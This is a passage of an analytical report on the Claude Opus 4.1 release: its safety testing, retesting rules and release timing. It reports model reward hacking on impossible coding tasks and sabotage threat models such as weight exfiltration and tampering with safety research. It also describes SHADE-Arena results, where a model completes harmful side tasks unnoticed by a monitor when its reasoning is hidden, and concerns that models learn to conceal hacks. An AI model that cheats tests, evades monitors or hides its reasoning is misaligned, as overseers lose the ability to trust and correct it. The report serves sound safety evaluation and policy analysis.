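| Impossible tasks, instructions not to hack | 19% | 18% | 7% |
| First training environment | 15% | 10% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 2% | 3% | 2% |
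| Average | 18.2% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 have the same average hacking rate because a five-point improvement in one training environment offsets small increases elsewhere. Without that environment, the average rises from 18.8% for Opus 4 to 19.8% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely than Opus 4 to hack in real use. That conclusion was fair, since customers don't work in the training environments.

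The increases could still be due to chance. Anthropic didn't publish margins of error or the number of runs, and the largest increase, from 9% to 12%, would need about 800 independent runs per model to be statistically significant.

The definition of a hack can change the measured rate by far more than three points. *EvilGenie* (2025), which introduced a separate benchmark, used GPT-5 to judge Sonnet 4's solutions. GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of runs under a strict definition and 25.3% when heuristic solutions also counted. *EvilGenie* also noted that Anthropic had not released its problems or hidden tests and had said very little about its classifiers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which definition is closer to Anthropic's.

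An outside test gives some support to the ranking of Opus 4.1 below Sonnet 4. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changed the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.1 cheated on 54% of the tasks, Sonnet 4 on 48%, and GPT-5 on 76%. The headline comparison does not include Opus 4, so it does not show whether the update made cheating more common.

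### The errors in the May system card

In a footnote to these results, Anthropic corrected two figures from May. It had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of impossible tasks when told not to, but the correct figure was 19%. It also changed the figure for Sonnet 4 from 10% to 7%. Anthropic did not explain how it found the error, though it had enlarged the samples for this test and needed figures for Opus 4 to compare with the new model.

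The correction reverses one of the May card's conclusions. Anthropic had written that the instruction not to hack reduced cheating more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4, and that Opus 4 might therefore be easier to steer. The corrected figures show that Sonnet 4 responded better to the instruction. Its cheating rate fell from 51% to 7%, a factor of 7.3, while Opus 4's fell from 51% to 19%, a factor of 2.7.

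The error would also have made cheating appear to have more than tripled, from the old figure of 5% to Opus 4.1's 18%, when the rate had barely changed. A developer risks such mistakes if it tests only the new model and takes the old one's score from an earlier document.

Anthropic published the correction on 5 August but did not amend the May card until 2 September, so anyone who read only that card in the meantime would have seen the wrong number. The text below the table in the amended card still gives the old conclusion, including the "over 9×" reduction and the claim that Opus 4 may be more steerable.

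The addendum also corrects a second error, in a test of whether a model could get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks. The May card had shown wrong scores on two of the criteria. Anthropic had attributed the new models' lower scores on one of them to their different approach to molecular biology, but that drop may not have been real. The May card's list of changes does not mention this correction.

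### What later reviews added

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published on 28 October 2025, twelve weeks after the release, gave a broader assessment. It examined sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example, by tampering with safety research, inserting hidden weaknesses into code or copying its own weights out of the company.

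In the full report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. Its main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The company also relied on monitoring and security to catch harmful actions.

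The report explicitly covers Opus 4.1 and excludes the later Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. In an appendix, Anthropic goes through 13 conditions that must hold for the argument to apply to another model. For six of them, including the strength of its security and the absence of heavy government reliance on Claude, it notes that the release of Opus 4.1 changed nothing. Another condition is that the model's reasoning has improved by less than three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. Opus 4.1 appears to have met this condition comfortably, since its 1.4-point gain on Epoch AI's general index amounts to little more than one month of progress at the index's recent pace.

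The appendix also discloses a test that Anthropic ran before the release but left out of the addendum. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a second model that monitors it. Opus 4 succeeded in 26% of attempts when it could reason in a space hidden from the monitor, but in none when the monitor could read its extended thinking, because it kept mentioning the side task. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 was no more capable on the test and no more concerning, but gave no scores.

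Anthropic suggests in the report that a light audit of a similar model might consist of the automated audit, the blackmail test, SHADE-Arena and a review of the training data. It lists the first three for Opus 4.1 but not the data review. The suggested audit was only an example, and Anthropic may have reviewed the data without saying so. Still, a review would have been useful because the case for a light audit depended on Opus 4.1 having been built to behave like Opus 4.

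In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the nonprofit METR agreed that the risk was low and that the report covered Opus 4.1. It based the second judgement partly on unpublished details of how the two models differed. The review gives some independent support to Anthropic's claim that the update was small, but METR could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute that Anthropic shared with it.

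METR was less confident than Anthropic in the behavioural tests. It thought Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests or conceal bad motives without showing this in its written reasoning. It also worried that, because Anthropic had penalised the reward hacks it caught during training, the model might have learned to hide them. A low rate of detected hacks could then mean either that the model cheated less or that it hid its cheating better. METR still considered significant sabotage unlikely, mainly because the model's abilities were limited.

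Both documents exclude harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help. They therefore provide no new information about whether Opus 4.1 could help someone build a weapon, and they don't make up for the missing tests with human participants and biosecurity experts.

### What a shortened round can detect

Anthropic designed its light behavioral check to catch large, unexpected shifts, and the check was well suited to that. One such shift occurred during the training of Opus 4, when Anthropic accidentally left out a relevant dataset and early candidate models would readily help plan terrorist attacks if prompted. Anthropic fixed this partly by restoring the data. A similar mistake in training Opus 4.1 would probably have shown up in both the refusal test and the audit.

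Small changes in ability are much harder to detect with so few tasks. On the 35 Cybench challenges, Opus 4.1 would have needed to solve about six that Opus 4 had failed, and fail none that Opus 4 had solved, for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the improvement.

The tests could also miss rare behaviour. If a model never does something in 1,160 independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.26% at the 95% confidence level, or about 2,600 times in a million similar conversations. The limit is closer to 1% if the four conversations in each scenario tend to turn out the same way, because there are effectively only 290 separate trials.

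A comparison with the previous release can also miss slow drift. If the rate of flagged hacks rose by three points with each update, as it did on the tempting problems, four updates would take it from 9% to 21%, though no single increase might look alarming. Comparing each new model with the same older one would reveal the trend, if the developer reruns the older model whenever the test changes.

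## Other rules for deciding when an updated model is tested again

Anthropic's rule of fourfold effective compute or six months is one of several for deciding when an update needs new tests. OpenAI used a different rule in 2025, Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026, and lawmakers in Europe and California have added legal duties. Most of these rules probably would not have required a full round of testing for Opus 4.1 either. The rules differ more in what Anthropic would have had to publish, and when.

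### The exemption for models behind the frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed mainly at programmers, on 14 April 2025 without a system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". "Frontier" usually means at or near the limit of what AI can do.

GPT-4.1 improved on its predecessor much more than Opus 4.1 did. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that it scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's own testing. On the full set of 500 problems, that would be 107 more solved, compared with ten more for Opus 4.1. Yet OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, while Anthropic wrote 22 pages about its update.

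The exemption is easier to defend if a new model is compared with the best one its developer already offers, instead of with its predecessor. Attackers gain little from a weaker model if they can already use a stronger one. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better in one area. TechCrunch noted that GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A weaker model may also be more useful to an attacker if it answers dangerous requests that the stronger one refuses.

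The exemption would not have covered Opus 4.1, which was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, but it could have covered an update of the same size to Sonnet 4, which had weaker safeguards.

### OpenAI's written rule

OpenAI issued a new version of its counterpart to the RSP, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the day after GPT-4.1 came out. It sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards do not already address. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and incremental updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

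Opus 4.1 would fit the first example but not the second, since it was a leading model with a small gain. It would seem to be exempt from weapons testing under the general test, because the safeguards it inherited from Opus 4 already addressed that risk. For hacking and self-improvement, someone would have to judge whether such a small update could plausibly reach a threshold. OpenAI refers unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders.

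If the group decided that the framework applied, the model would have to go through automated tests before release. OpenAI says it runs these with the best available scaffolds and on a version of the model that almost never refuses. Anthropic mentioned no such version in its shortened round for Opus 4.1. The group could then ask for "deep dives", such as sessions with experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI's rule might therefore have required either less or more testing than Anthropic did voluntarily, depending on whether the group decided that the framework applied.

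The example about incremental updates is also somewhat circular, because a developer has to measure a gain before calling it unexpectedly large. OpenAI could first screen updates with the ordinary benchmarks it runs during development, but a coding benchmark may not detect a new skill in virology.

OpenAI adds in a footnote that models it has fine-tuned, distilled (trained to imitate a larger model) or quantized (compressed by storing the weights less precisely) will ordinarily need no extra safety measures if it found the original model to be below the High threshold, the lower of its two. This exemption would not have covered Opus 4.1, because OpenAI's High threshold for weapons is meaningful help to people with basic technical training, and Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a similar threshold.

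Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had backed off an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models. CyberScoop quoted him as saying that people could reasonably disagree about whether such tests were needed, and that dropping a commitment was better than leaving it in place but not following it. He wanted OpenAI to be clearer about the change.

OpenAI has a separate rule for publishing test results. It promises to release them for "major deployments", a term it does not define, so it could test an update and publish nothing about it.

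OpenAI has begun to replace these rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. That trigger comes well before release, at a stage of training that Anthropic's effective-compute criterion, read strictly, leaves out. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. A developer with rules like these would have to review an update such as Opus 4.1 several times, however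 small the gain.

### Short addenda and full system cards

OpenAI handled GPT-5.1 much as Anthropic had handled Opus 4.1. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 97 days after GPT-5's release, describes the company's safeguards as "largely the same" and refers readers to the GPT-5 card for details. It then gives new results for baseline safety tests, including tests of disallowed content.

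By then OpenAI had expanded those tests to cover how a model responds to users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and whether it encourages unhealthy emotional dependence. An updated model can do worse on either without becoming more capable, so a developer that retests only after a gain in capability could miss the decline.

Anthropic returned to full system cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, although their version numbers also suggest small updates. Anthropic relied on the May assessment of Opus 4 to justify the safety level of Opus 4.1, but for Opus 4.6 it made a new determination that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for being able to do a junior researcher's whole job.

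Anthropic said in February 2026 that ruling out this threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6.

The promise used a fixed baseline, Opus 4.5, so a series of small updates would eventually trigger a report. But Anthropic still had to decide when a model clearly exceeded that baseline. An update as small as Opus 4.1 might well not have triggered a report.

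Relying on an earlier assessment is risky when the earlier model was close to the line for concern, as Anthropic's difficulty with Opus 4.6 also shows. Opus 4 was well below that line on AI research. If it had been just under, even a small update would have needed its own test.

### Anthropic's reporting rule since February 2026

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since July. It no longer includes the phrase "notably more capable" or the fourfold and six-month criteria. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's publicly available models, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic says it will not publish a Risk Report with each new model.

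A release triggers a separate analysis only if Anthropic determines that the new model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy doesn't define that phrase by a multiple, test score or period of time. Opus 4.1 would almost certainly not have met this standard, so the policy would have required no new analysis on 5 August. Anthropic would have had to include the model in its next Risk Report, and it says it will probably assess similar models together in these reports. It might still have published a system card, but section 3.1 doesn't require one.

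Since July, a Risk Report has only had to cover models available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Under this rule, if Anthropic had chosen 4 August 2025, the day before it released Opus 4.1, it could have published that report on 3 September without covering the model. If the next report had come out six months later, on 3 March, Opus 4.1 would have been on sale for 210 days before a report had to cover it.

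Anthropic has also changed the baseline for the separate analysis. In version 3.0, it compared a new model with those in the most recent Risk Report. In version 3.4, it compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. The baseline can therefore move with each release, which allows many small updates to add up without ever triggering an analysis.

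The regular reports limit how much the gains from successive updates can accumulate. With an update every 75 days, each raising effective compute 1.5-fold, no more than three fit into six months, so the gain between two reports is at most about 3.4-fold. The 30-day allowance can extend this slightly. The old rule would have required a comprehensive assessment at about the same point, including tests that could show the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. A Risk Report must contain evaluation results for each model it covers, but the policy leaves the choice of tests largely to Anthropic.

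The new rule requires more than the old one for models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, and at least 200 employees must receive it without redactions. Outside review is mandatory only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review. Under these rules, outsiders have no role in deciding whether an update is significant enough to analyse.

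### European law

Of the laws discussed here, only the European Union's AI Act applied on 5 August 2025. Its obligations for general-purpose models had begun on 2 August, though the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025.

It therefore mattered whether Opus 4.1 was legally a new model or a later version of Opus 4. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model remains the same model when its developer trains it further after the main pretraining run. Anthropic could probably claim the 2027 deadline if it built Opus 4.1 on Opus 4's pretrained network, as seems likely, but the obligations applied at once if it had pretrained a new network.

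Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. That threshold is far above the 1% or less that was typical of the fine-tuning Davidson and colleagues studied.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, deals with updates more directly. Developers who sign it describe their safety assessment in a Model Report for the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the Code. OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting a model's risks. Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further post-training, a riskier use of the model, and a serious incident.

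OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

If Anthropic had followed the same approach, it would probably not have updated its report for Opus 4.1, because the dangerous-capability scores barely changed and refusals improved. The exemption for a forthcoming model might also have applied, since Anthropic promised larger improvements "in the coming weeks", but only if it planned to release the new model within a month. That exemption is sensible when the next model arrives on time, but the old report stays out of date for longer if the release is delayed.

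OpenAI says it may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the model needs a new report or more safeguards. Anthropic's shortened round of tests for Opus 4.1 was much like this. OpenAI's approach has an advantage over the strict reading of effective compute because it includes post-training as a possible reason for a new assessment.

The law also covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's own policy. The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as starting at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An update could therefore need a new assessment under one document but not the other.

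### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 was still a bill when Opus 4.1 came out. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the operations used for later fine-tuning.

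SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". If the law had applied in August, Anthropic could have argued that an update that solved ten more problems on SWE-bench Verified was not substantial. Anthropic would have had little reason to risk that argument, because it was already publishing an addendum with the kind of information a transparency report contains. A developer that would prefer to publish nothing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, has more to gain from reading the term narrowly.

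*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks like the RSP as a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. That may partly explain why the legal tests resemble the companies' own. The developer makes the first judgement about what counts as "materially" or "substantially", much as it does with "significantly more capable". But the authorities can challenge a developer's reading of the law, while Anthropic makes the final decision on what its own policy means.

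| Rule | Who decides | What the developer publishes | Opus 4.1 at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP 2.2 | Anthropic | A summary of its findings | No new tests required |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Its Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases | Results for "major deployments" | Unclear |
| Anthropic's RSP 3.4 | Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months | No separate analysis required |
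| EU Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | The developer, subject to the AI Office | System cards, alongside the Model Report | Probably no updated report |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, subject to the state | A transparency report | Unclear, had the law applied |

### What each kind of trigger misses

A developer can retest a model after a set increase in computation, after a set period, after a measured gain in capability, or at every release. Each of these rules misses some kinds of change.

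| Change | Computation | Elapsed time | Measured capability | Every release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining weakens refusals but adds no ability | Missed | Caught late | Missed | Caught |
| Reinforcement learning brings a large gain in ten weeks | Probably missed | Caught late | Caught, if the tests cover the skill | Caught |
| New tools make an unchanged model more dangerous | Missed | Caught late | Caught only if someone retests the model | Missed |
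| Staff start using a much stronger model that is not for sale | Caught | Caught late | Caught | Missed |

A developer knows in advance how much computation a training run will use, so a rule based on computation lets it schedule tests before training ends. The rule works less well as developers get more of their gains from later stages of training. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2025 for relying more on automated tests, saying that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

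Elapsed time is the only trigger that outsiders can check with a calendar, if the developer publishes the date of each assessment. But it works badly when progress is uneven.

Measured capability is closest to what matters, but the measurement is noisy. Suppose a developer runs a full assessment whenever a screening score rises by at least five points, and the standard error of the difference is two points. The rule will miss an update with a true gain of seven points about 16% of the time, and will trigger an assessment of one with a true gain of three points equally often. Lowering the threshold to three points would cut the chance of missing the seven-point gain to about 2%, but the three-point gain would then trigger a full assessment half the time.

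Testing at every release leaves the least room for argument about how large an update is, but it would take a lot of time if every test were a full one. Anthropic's old policy aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment in about a month, so a company releasing an update every 75 days would spend about 40% of its time on assessments. Developers could respond by saving up improvements for fewer, larger releases.

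Developers could also make changes that don't count as releases, as Anthropic did when it rewrote the Claude application's system prompt in July 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* covers some of these changes, because OpenAI also applies it to significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as adding major features or letting customers fine-tune it. A new system prompt would probably be too minor to qualify.

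## Whether the release was timed against GPT-5

No known document shows that Anthropic chose 5 August because of GPT-5. The company knew GPT-5 would launch soon and had commercial reasons to release an update first. But the evidence would be much the same if Anthropic had released Opus 4.1 simply because it was ready. The reporters who described it as a response to GPT-5 were inferring this from the dates.

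### The week of the two releases

On 1 August, news came out that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reported the statements both companies gave to Wired. Christopher Nulty, an Anthropic spokesperson, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of GPT-5's launch, which he called "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, train competing models or reverse engineer the service. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that evaluating other companies' systems was "industry standard" and helped measure progress and improve safety.

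Nulty was talking about Claude Code, which engineers use to write software, while Wong was talking about tests. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI's access to Claude* reports, citing Wired's sources, that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools, which would have let it compare Claude with its own model. OpenAI may have used Claude for both coding and testing. Testing Claude is hard to describe as building a competing product, but having it write code for GPT-5 would come much closer. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so it was presumably objecting to something else. Anthropic had also cut off the coding company Windsurf earlier that year, after rumours that OpenAI might buy it.

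The dispute shows that Anthropic was thinking about GPT-5 by 1 August and expected it soon, but not when Anthropic had planned to release Opus 4.1.

The first signs of the new model came from people who search AI products for unreleased features. TestingCatalog's *Claude 4.1 likely in internal testing as Anthropic prepares safety checks* (2025) cites the site's 1 August post, which reported that Anthropic had begun testing Neptune v4, a new version of a safety system around Claude. TestingCatalog expected the red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, to take about a week. On 4 August another account found references to Opus 4.1 in configuration files. The leaks did not spread widely, and Willison still called the model a surprise the next day.

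| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Withdrawal of OpenAI's access becomes public; report of tests on a safety system | |
| 2 August | | Chief executive Sam Altman promises launches "over the next couple of months" |
| 3 August | | Altman posts a screenshot with "ChatGPT 5" in it |
| 4 August | References to Opus 4.1 leak | |
| 5 August | Releases Opus 4.1 | Releases two open-weight models; Altman promises "a big upgrade later this week" |
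| 6 August | | Announces a livestream for the next day |
| 7 August | | Releases GPT-5 |

OpenAI released its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on Tuesday 5 August, the same day Anthropic released Opus 4.1. PYMNTS paired the launches in its headline, *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.1 in Dueling Releases With OpenAI*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases More Powerful AI Model Ahead of GPT-5 Launch* (2025) is time-stamped 16:30 UTC that day. OpenAI scheduled its GPT-5 livestream for 17:00 UTC on 7 August, about 48 hours later.

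### What people knew about GPT-5's date

To plan a release just before GPT-5, Anthropic would have needed some idea of when GPT-5 was coming, and a rough date was public. On 25 July, Deccan Herald's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5 in August* (2025) carried a Reuters item citing a report in The Verge that the model was expected in early August. The Verge warned that OpenAI often moved its dates because of development problems, a shortage of servers, or rivals' announcements and leaks.

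The signals over the next ten days were mixed. TechRadar's *Sam Altman hints at ChatGPT-5 delays and posts about 'capacity crunches'* (2025) interpreted Altman's post of 2 August, which mentioned the next couple of months, as a hint that the model might be late. Altman posted his screenshot a day later. Press estimates on 5 August still differed by weeks. Trabucchi's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.1 while the market awaits GPT-5* (2025) cited some sources who expected the model at the end of August, while Bloomberg reported that it could come "as soon as this month".

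On the day Anthropic announced Opus 4.1, Altman promised a big upgrade later that week. iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI Teases Big Reveal* (2025) quotes his post but doesn't give the hour, so it is unclear whether he wrote it before or after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI confirmed the Thursday livestream only on 6 August. TechRadar's *The wait's almost over* (2025) noted that OpenAI hinted at the model by replacing the "s" in "livestream" with a 5. The exact date had leaked, at least to a limited extent, before the launch. LatestLY's *GPT-5 Release* (2025) links to a headline in which Flowith, another AI company, named 7 August.

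Anthropic may have known more than the public did about when GPT-5 would be released. According to Axios' *OpenAI aims GPT-5 at Anthropic's coding crown* (2025), the early testers whose comments OpenAI presented at the launch included Cursor and Windsurf, two coding companies that also used Claude. People at either company could have mentioned a date to Anthropic, though nobody has reported that they did. Even without knowing the date, Anthropic could have tried to be first by releasing Opus 4.1 as soon as possible.

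### What each explanation predicts

Anthropic might have moved the release forward to precede GPT-5, or it might have followed a schedule unrelated to OpenAI. It might also have begun shipping small updates as they became ready, which would explain why Opus 4.1 existed but not its release date.

There are two possible signs that Anthropic hurried the release and left work unfinished, both weak. TestingCatalog expected red teaming of a safety system, Neptune v4, to last until about 8 August, and thought such tests usually preceded a release by at least a week or two. Opus 4.1 came out four days after the first report. But the site only assumed that Neptune was connected to the new model. Anthropic could have released Opus 4.1 with the safeguards it already had for Opus 4 and finished testing Neptune later.

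Opus 4.1's identifier contains its release date, while Opus 4's contains a date eight days before its release. Customers had already tried Opus 4.1 by its release date, so the date in its identifier is probably the planned launch date, not a sign that Anthropic released the model within a day of finishing it.

Preparations for the release were well under way before anyone outside OpenAI could be sure of GPT-5's date, as they would have been if Anthropic had set its schedule independently. On launch day Anthropic had the model on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, test reports from three customers, a system card addendum and an interview with Bloomberg. GitHub was ready to offer the model in Copilot, its coding assistant. Anthropic could hardly have arranged all this in the hours after Altman's post, so the release was not improvised. But a company with everything in place can still bring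 a launch forward by a few days. The date on which Anthropic first told Amazon, Google or GitHub to expect the model would largely settle the question.

The closeness of the dates is the best evidence that Anthropic had GPT-5 in mind, and its strength can be roughly estimated. If Anthropic had an update almost ready in late July and was equally likely to release it on any weekday in a six-week period, the chance of releasing it on one of the two weekdays before GPT-5 was 2 in 30, or about 7%. A company trying to release just before GPT-5 might hit one of those days half the time. Under these assumptions, the dates are 7.5 times as likely if Anthropic timed the release as if it didn't.

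Given the dates, someone who thinks AI companies time one release in five against a rival should put the chance that this one was timed at about 65%. Someone who starts from one in twenty should end up at about 28%. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 all came out on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. If Anthropic only considers those three days for releases, an untimed release would land just before GPT-5 11% of the time, and the 65% drops to 53%. On these guesses, the dates justify only a suspicion that Anthropic timed the release.

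More frequent updates also make coincidences more common. A company that releases a model every ten weeks has a 4% chance of landing on one of two particular working days, and one that releases every five weeks has an 8% chance. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies launched GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in the same week of February 2026. That could mean they time their releases around each other's, or only that both release often.

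Alternatively, OpenAI may have timed GPT-5's release in response to Opus 4.1, which had leaked by 4 August. The Verge had said that rivals' announcements could shift OpenAI's release dates. But OpenAI's launch included an hour-long livestream and statements from several early testers, which would be hard to put together in three days, and Altman had been hinting at GPT-5 since before the leak.

### Krieger's account and the press's

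Anthropic's only known explanation comes from Mike Krieger, then its chief product officer, who told Bloomberg that the company had been "too focused on only shipping the really big upgrades". Bloomberg described Opus 4.1 as part of a shift towards more incremental improvements to the coding models, alongside the larger releases. The full story is still available in The Star as *Anthropic unveils more powerful AI model ahead of rival GPT-5 release*.

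Opus 4.1 fits well with the explanation that Anthropic was no longer waiting for big upgrades, since a company that was waiting would have held back a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. Still, one small update can't establish a habit, and a company that wanted to release something before GPT-5 would also have had to settle for whatever it had.

When Bloomberg asked him about OpenAI's upcoming release, Krieger said that what others did was up to them and that Anthropic had focused on what it could deliver for its existing customers. He did not say when Anthropic had set the release date or deny that GPT-5 had influenced it. His answer is weak evidence, because an executive would probably have said much the same whether or not the company had moved the launch.

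Several news organisations were more definite about the timing. PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* (2025), an Associated Press story, says Anthropic released its model "in anticipation" of GPT-5. A longer version of the same story, KSL's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified*, calls the release part of a race to leapfrog rivals on benchmarks. The Decoder's headline said Anthropic was preparing for GPT-5 by releasing the upgrade. None of them cites a document or a source inside Anthropic for the motive. They all had the same public dates to work from, so their agreement adds little to what the dates already suggest.

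VentureBeat reported speculation that Anthropic was speeding up its releases to protect its market share. It quoted a user, Alec Velikanov, who compared Opus 4.1 unfavourably with its competitors on user-interface work and wrote that it "feels like a rushed release to get ahead of GPT-5". He gave no sign of knowing how Anthropic had planned the launch, and a model can disappoint people without having been rushed. The article also made a small mistake about the date, putting the release on Monday instead of Tuesday.

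### The money at stake

Anthropic had good reason to worry about GPT-5, because its growth depended heavily on programmers, while OpenAI's income came from a much broader business. In August 2025 Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $5 billion, which according to VentureBeat was five times the figure of seven months earlier, and OpenAI's was $12 billion.

Anthropic also depended on two customers for much of its revenue. VentureBeat reported that Cursor and GitHub Copilot accounted for $1.4 billion of the $3.1 billion that Anthropic earned through its API. That is 45% of API revenue and about 28% of the company's total. Both coding assistants could run on other companies' models, and switching took little more than changing a setting. GitHub belonged to Microsoft, which also owned a large stake in OpenAI. Peter Gostev, who tracks AI companies' revenues, told VentureBeat that if both customers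 moved to OpenAI, "we might see some reversal in the market".

If Cursor and GitHub had moved half their spending to GPT-5, Anthropic would have lost $700 million a year, or 14% of its revenue. The company had been adding about $570 million of annualised revenue every month, so it would have made up the loss in roughly five weeks if the rest of the business had kept growing at that pace. The more serious danger was that this growth would stop.

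Anthropic was also raising money. Bloomberg reported that it was finalising a round of up to $5 billion at a valuation of $170 billion. That valuation depended on the company's prospects, so a rival's success in Anthropic's strongest market could have led investors to offer less or withdraw.

A more immediate benefit of going first was that Anthropic could call Opus 4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified the state of the art on 5 August. Two days later, OpenAI reported a slightly higher score for GPT-5. Without the update, OpenAI could have claimed a lead of 2.4 points instead of 0.4. No one has shown that Anthropic knew GPT-5's score in advance, but it could guess that a record would be easier to claim before the launch than after it. Anthropic's promise of larger improvements within weeks gave customers another reason to wait before switching.

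Opus 4.1 was an odd choice, though, if Anthropic's main aim was to keep its two big accounts, Cursor and GitHub, from switching. Gostev noted that almost every coding assistant used Claude Sonnet 4, which is cheaper than Opus, as its default model. An update to Sonnet would have done more to keep those customers. Perhaps Anthropic released an Opus update because that was what it had ready.

### What the customers did after GPT-5

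Cursor and JetBrains, which both make programming tools, changed their default model from Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 when OpenAI launched it, according to *Anthropic's ChatGPT*, an analysis by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Sacra put GPT-5's average running cost at 40–45% of Sonnet 4's and 15% of Opus 4.1's. In a statement for OpenAI, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said GPT-5 caught deeply hidden bugs and could complete long tasks.

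The change did not mean that Cursor stopped buying from Anthropic, because a default is only the model that users get if they don't choose one. Anthropic also kept growing. Sacra's company profile estimates that its annualised revenue reached $9 billion by the end of 2025, 80% above the August figure. The funding round closed in September at $13 billion, more than twice the amount Bloomberg had reported, at a valuation of $183 billion.

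By then the threat to the two customers came partly from Anthropic itself. Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies moved to Claude Code in large numbers between late 2025 and early 2026, often at the expense of GitHub Copilot and Cursor. In August 2025, Claude Code was bringing in $400 million a year. When programmers bought it directly, Anthropic no longer depended on another company's choice of default model.

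AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 survey with a similar result. Menlo Ventures, which had an interest in the result as an investor in Anthropic, polled 495 American corporate decision-makers and put Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54%.

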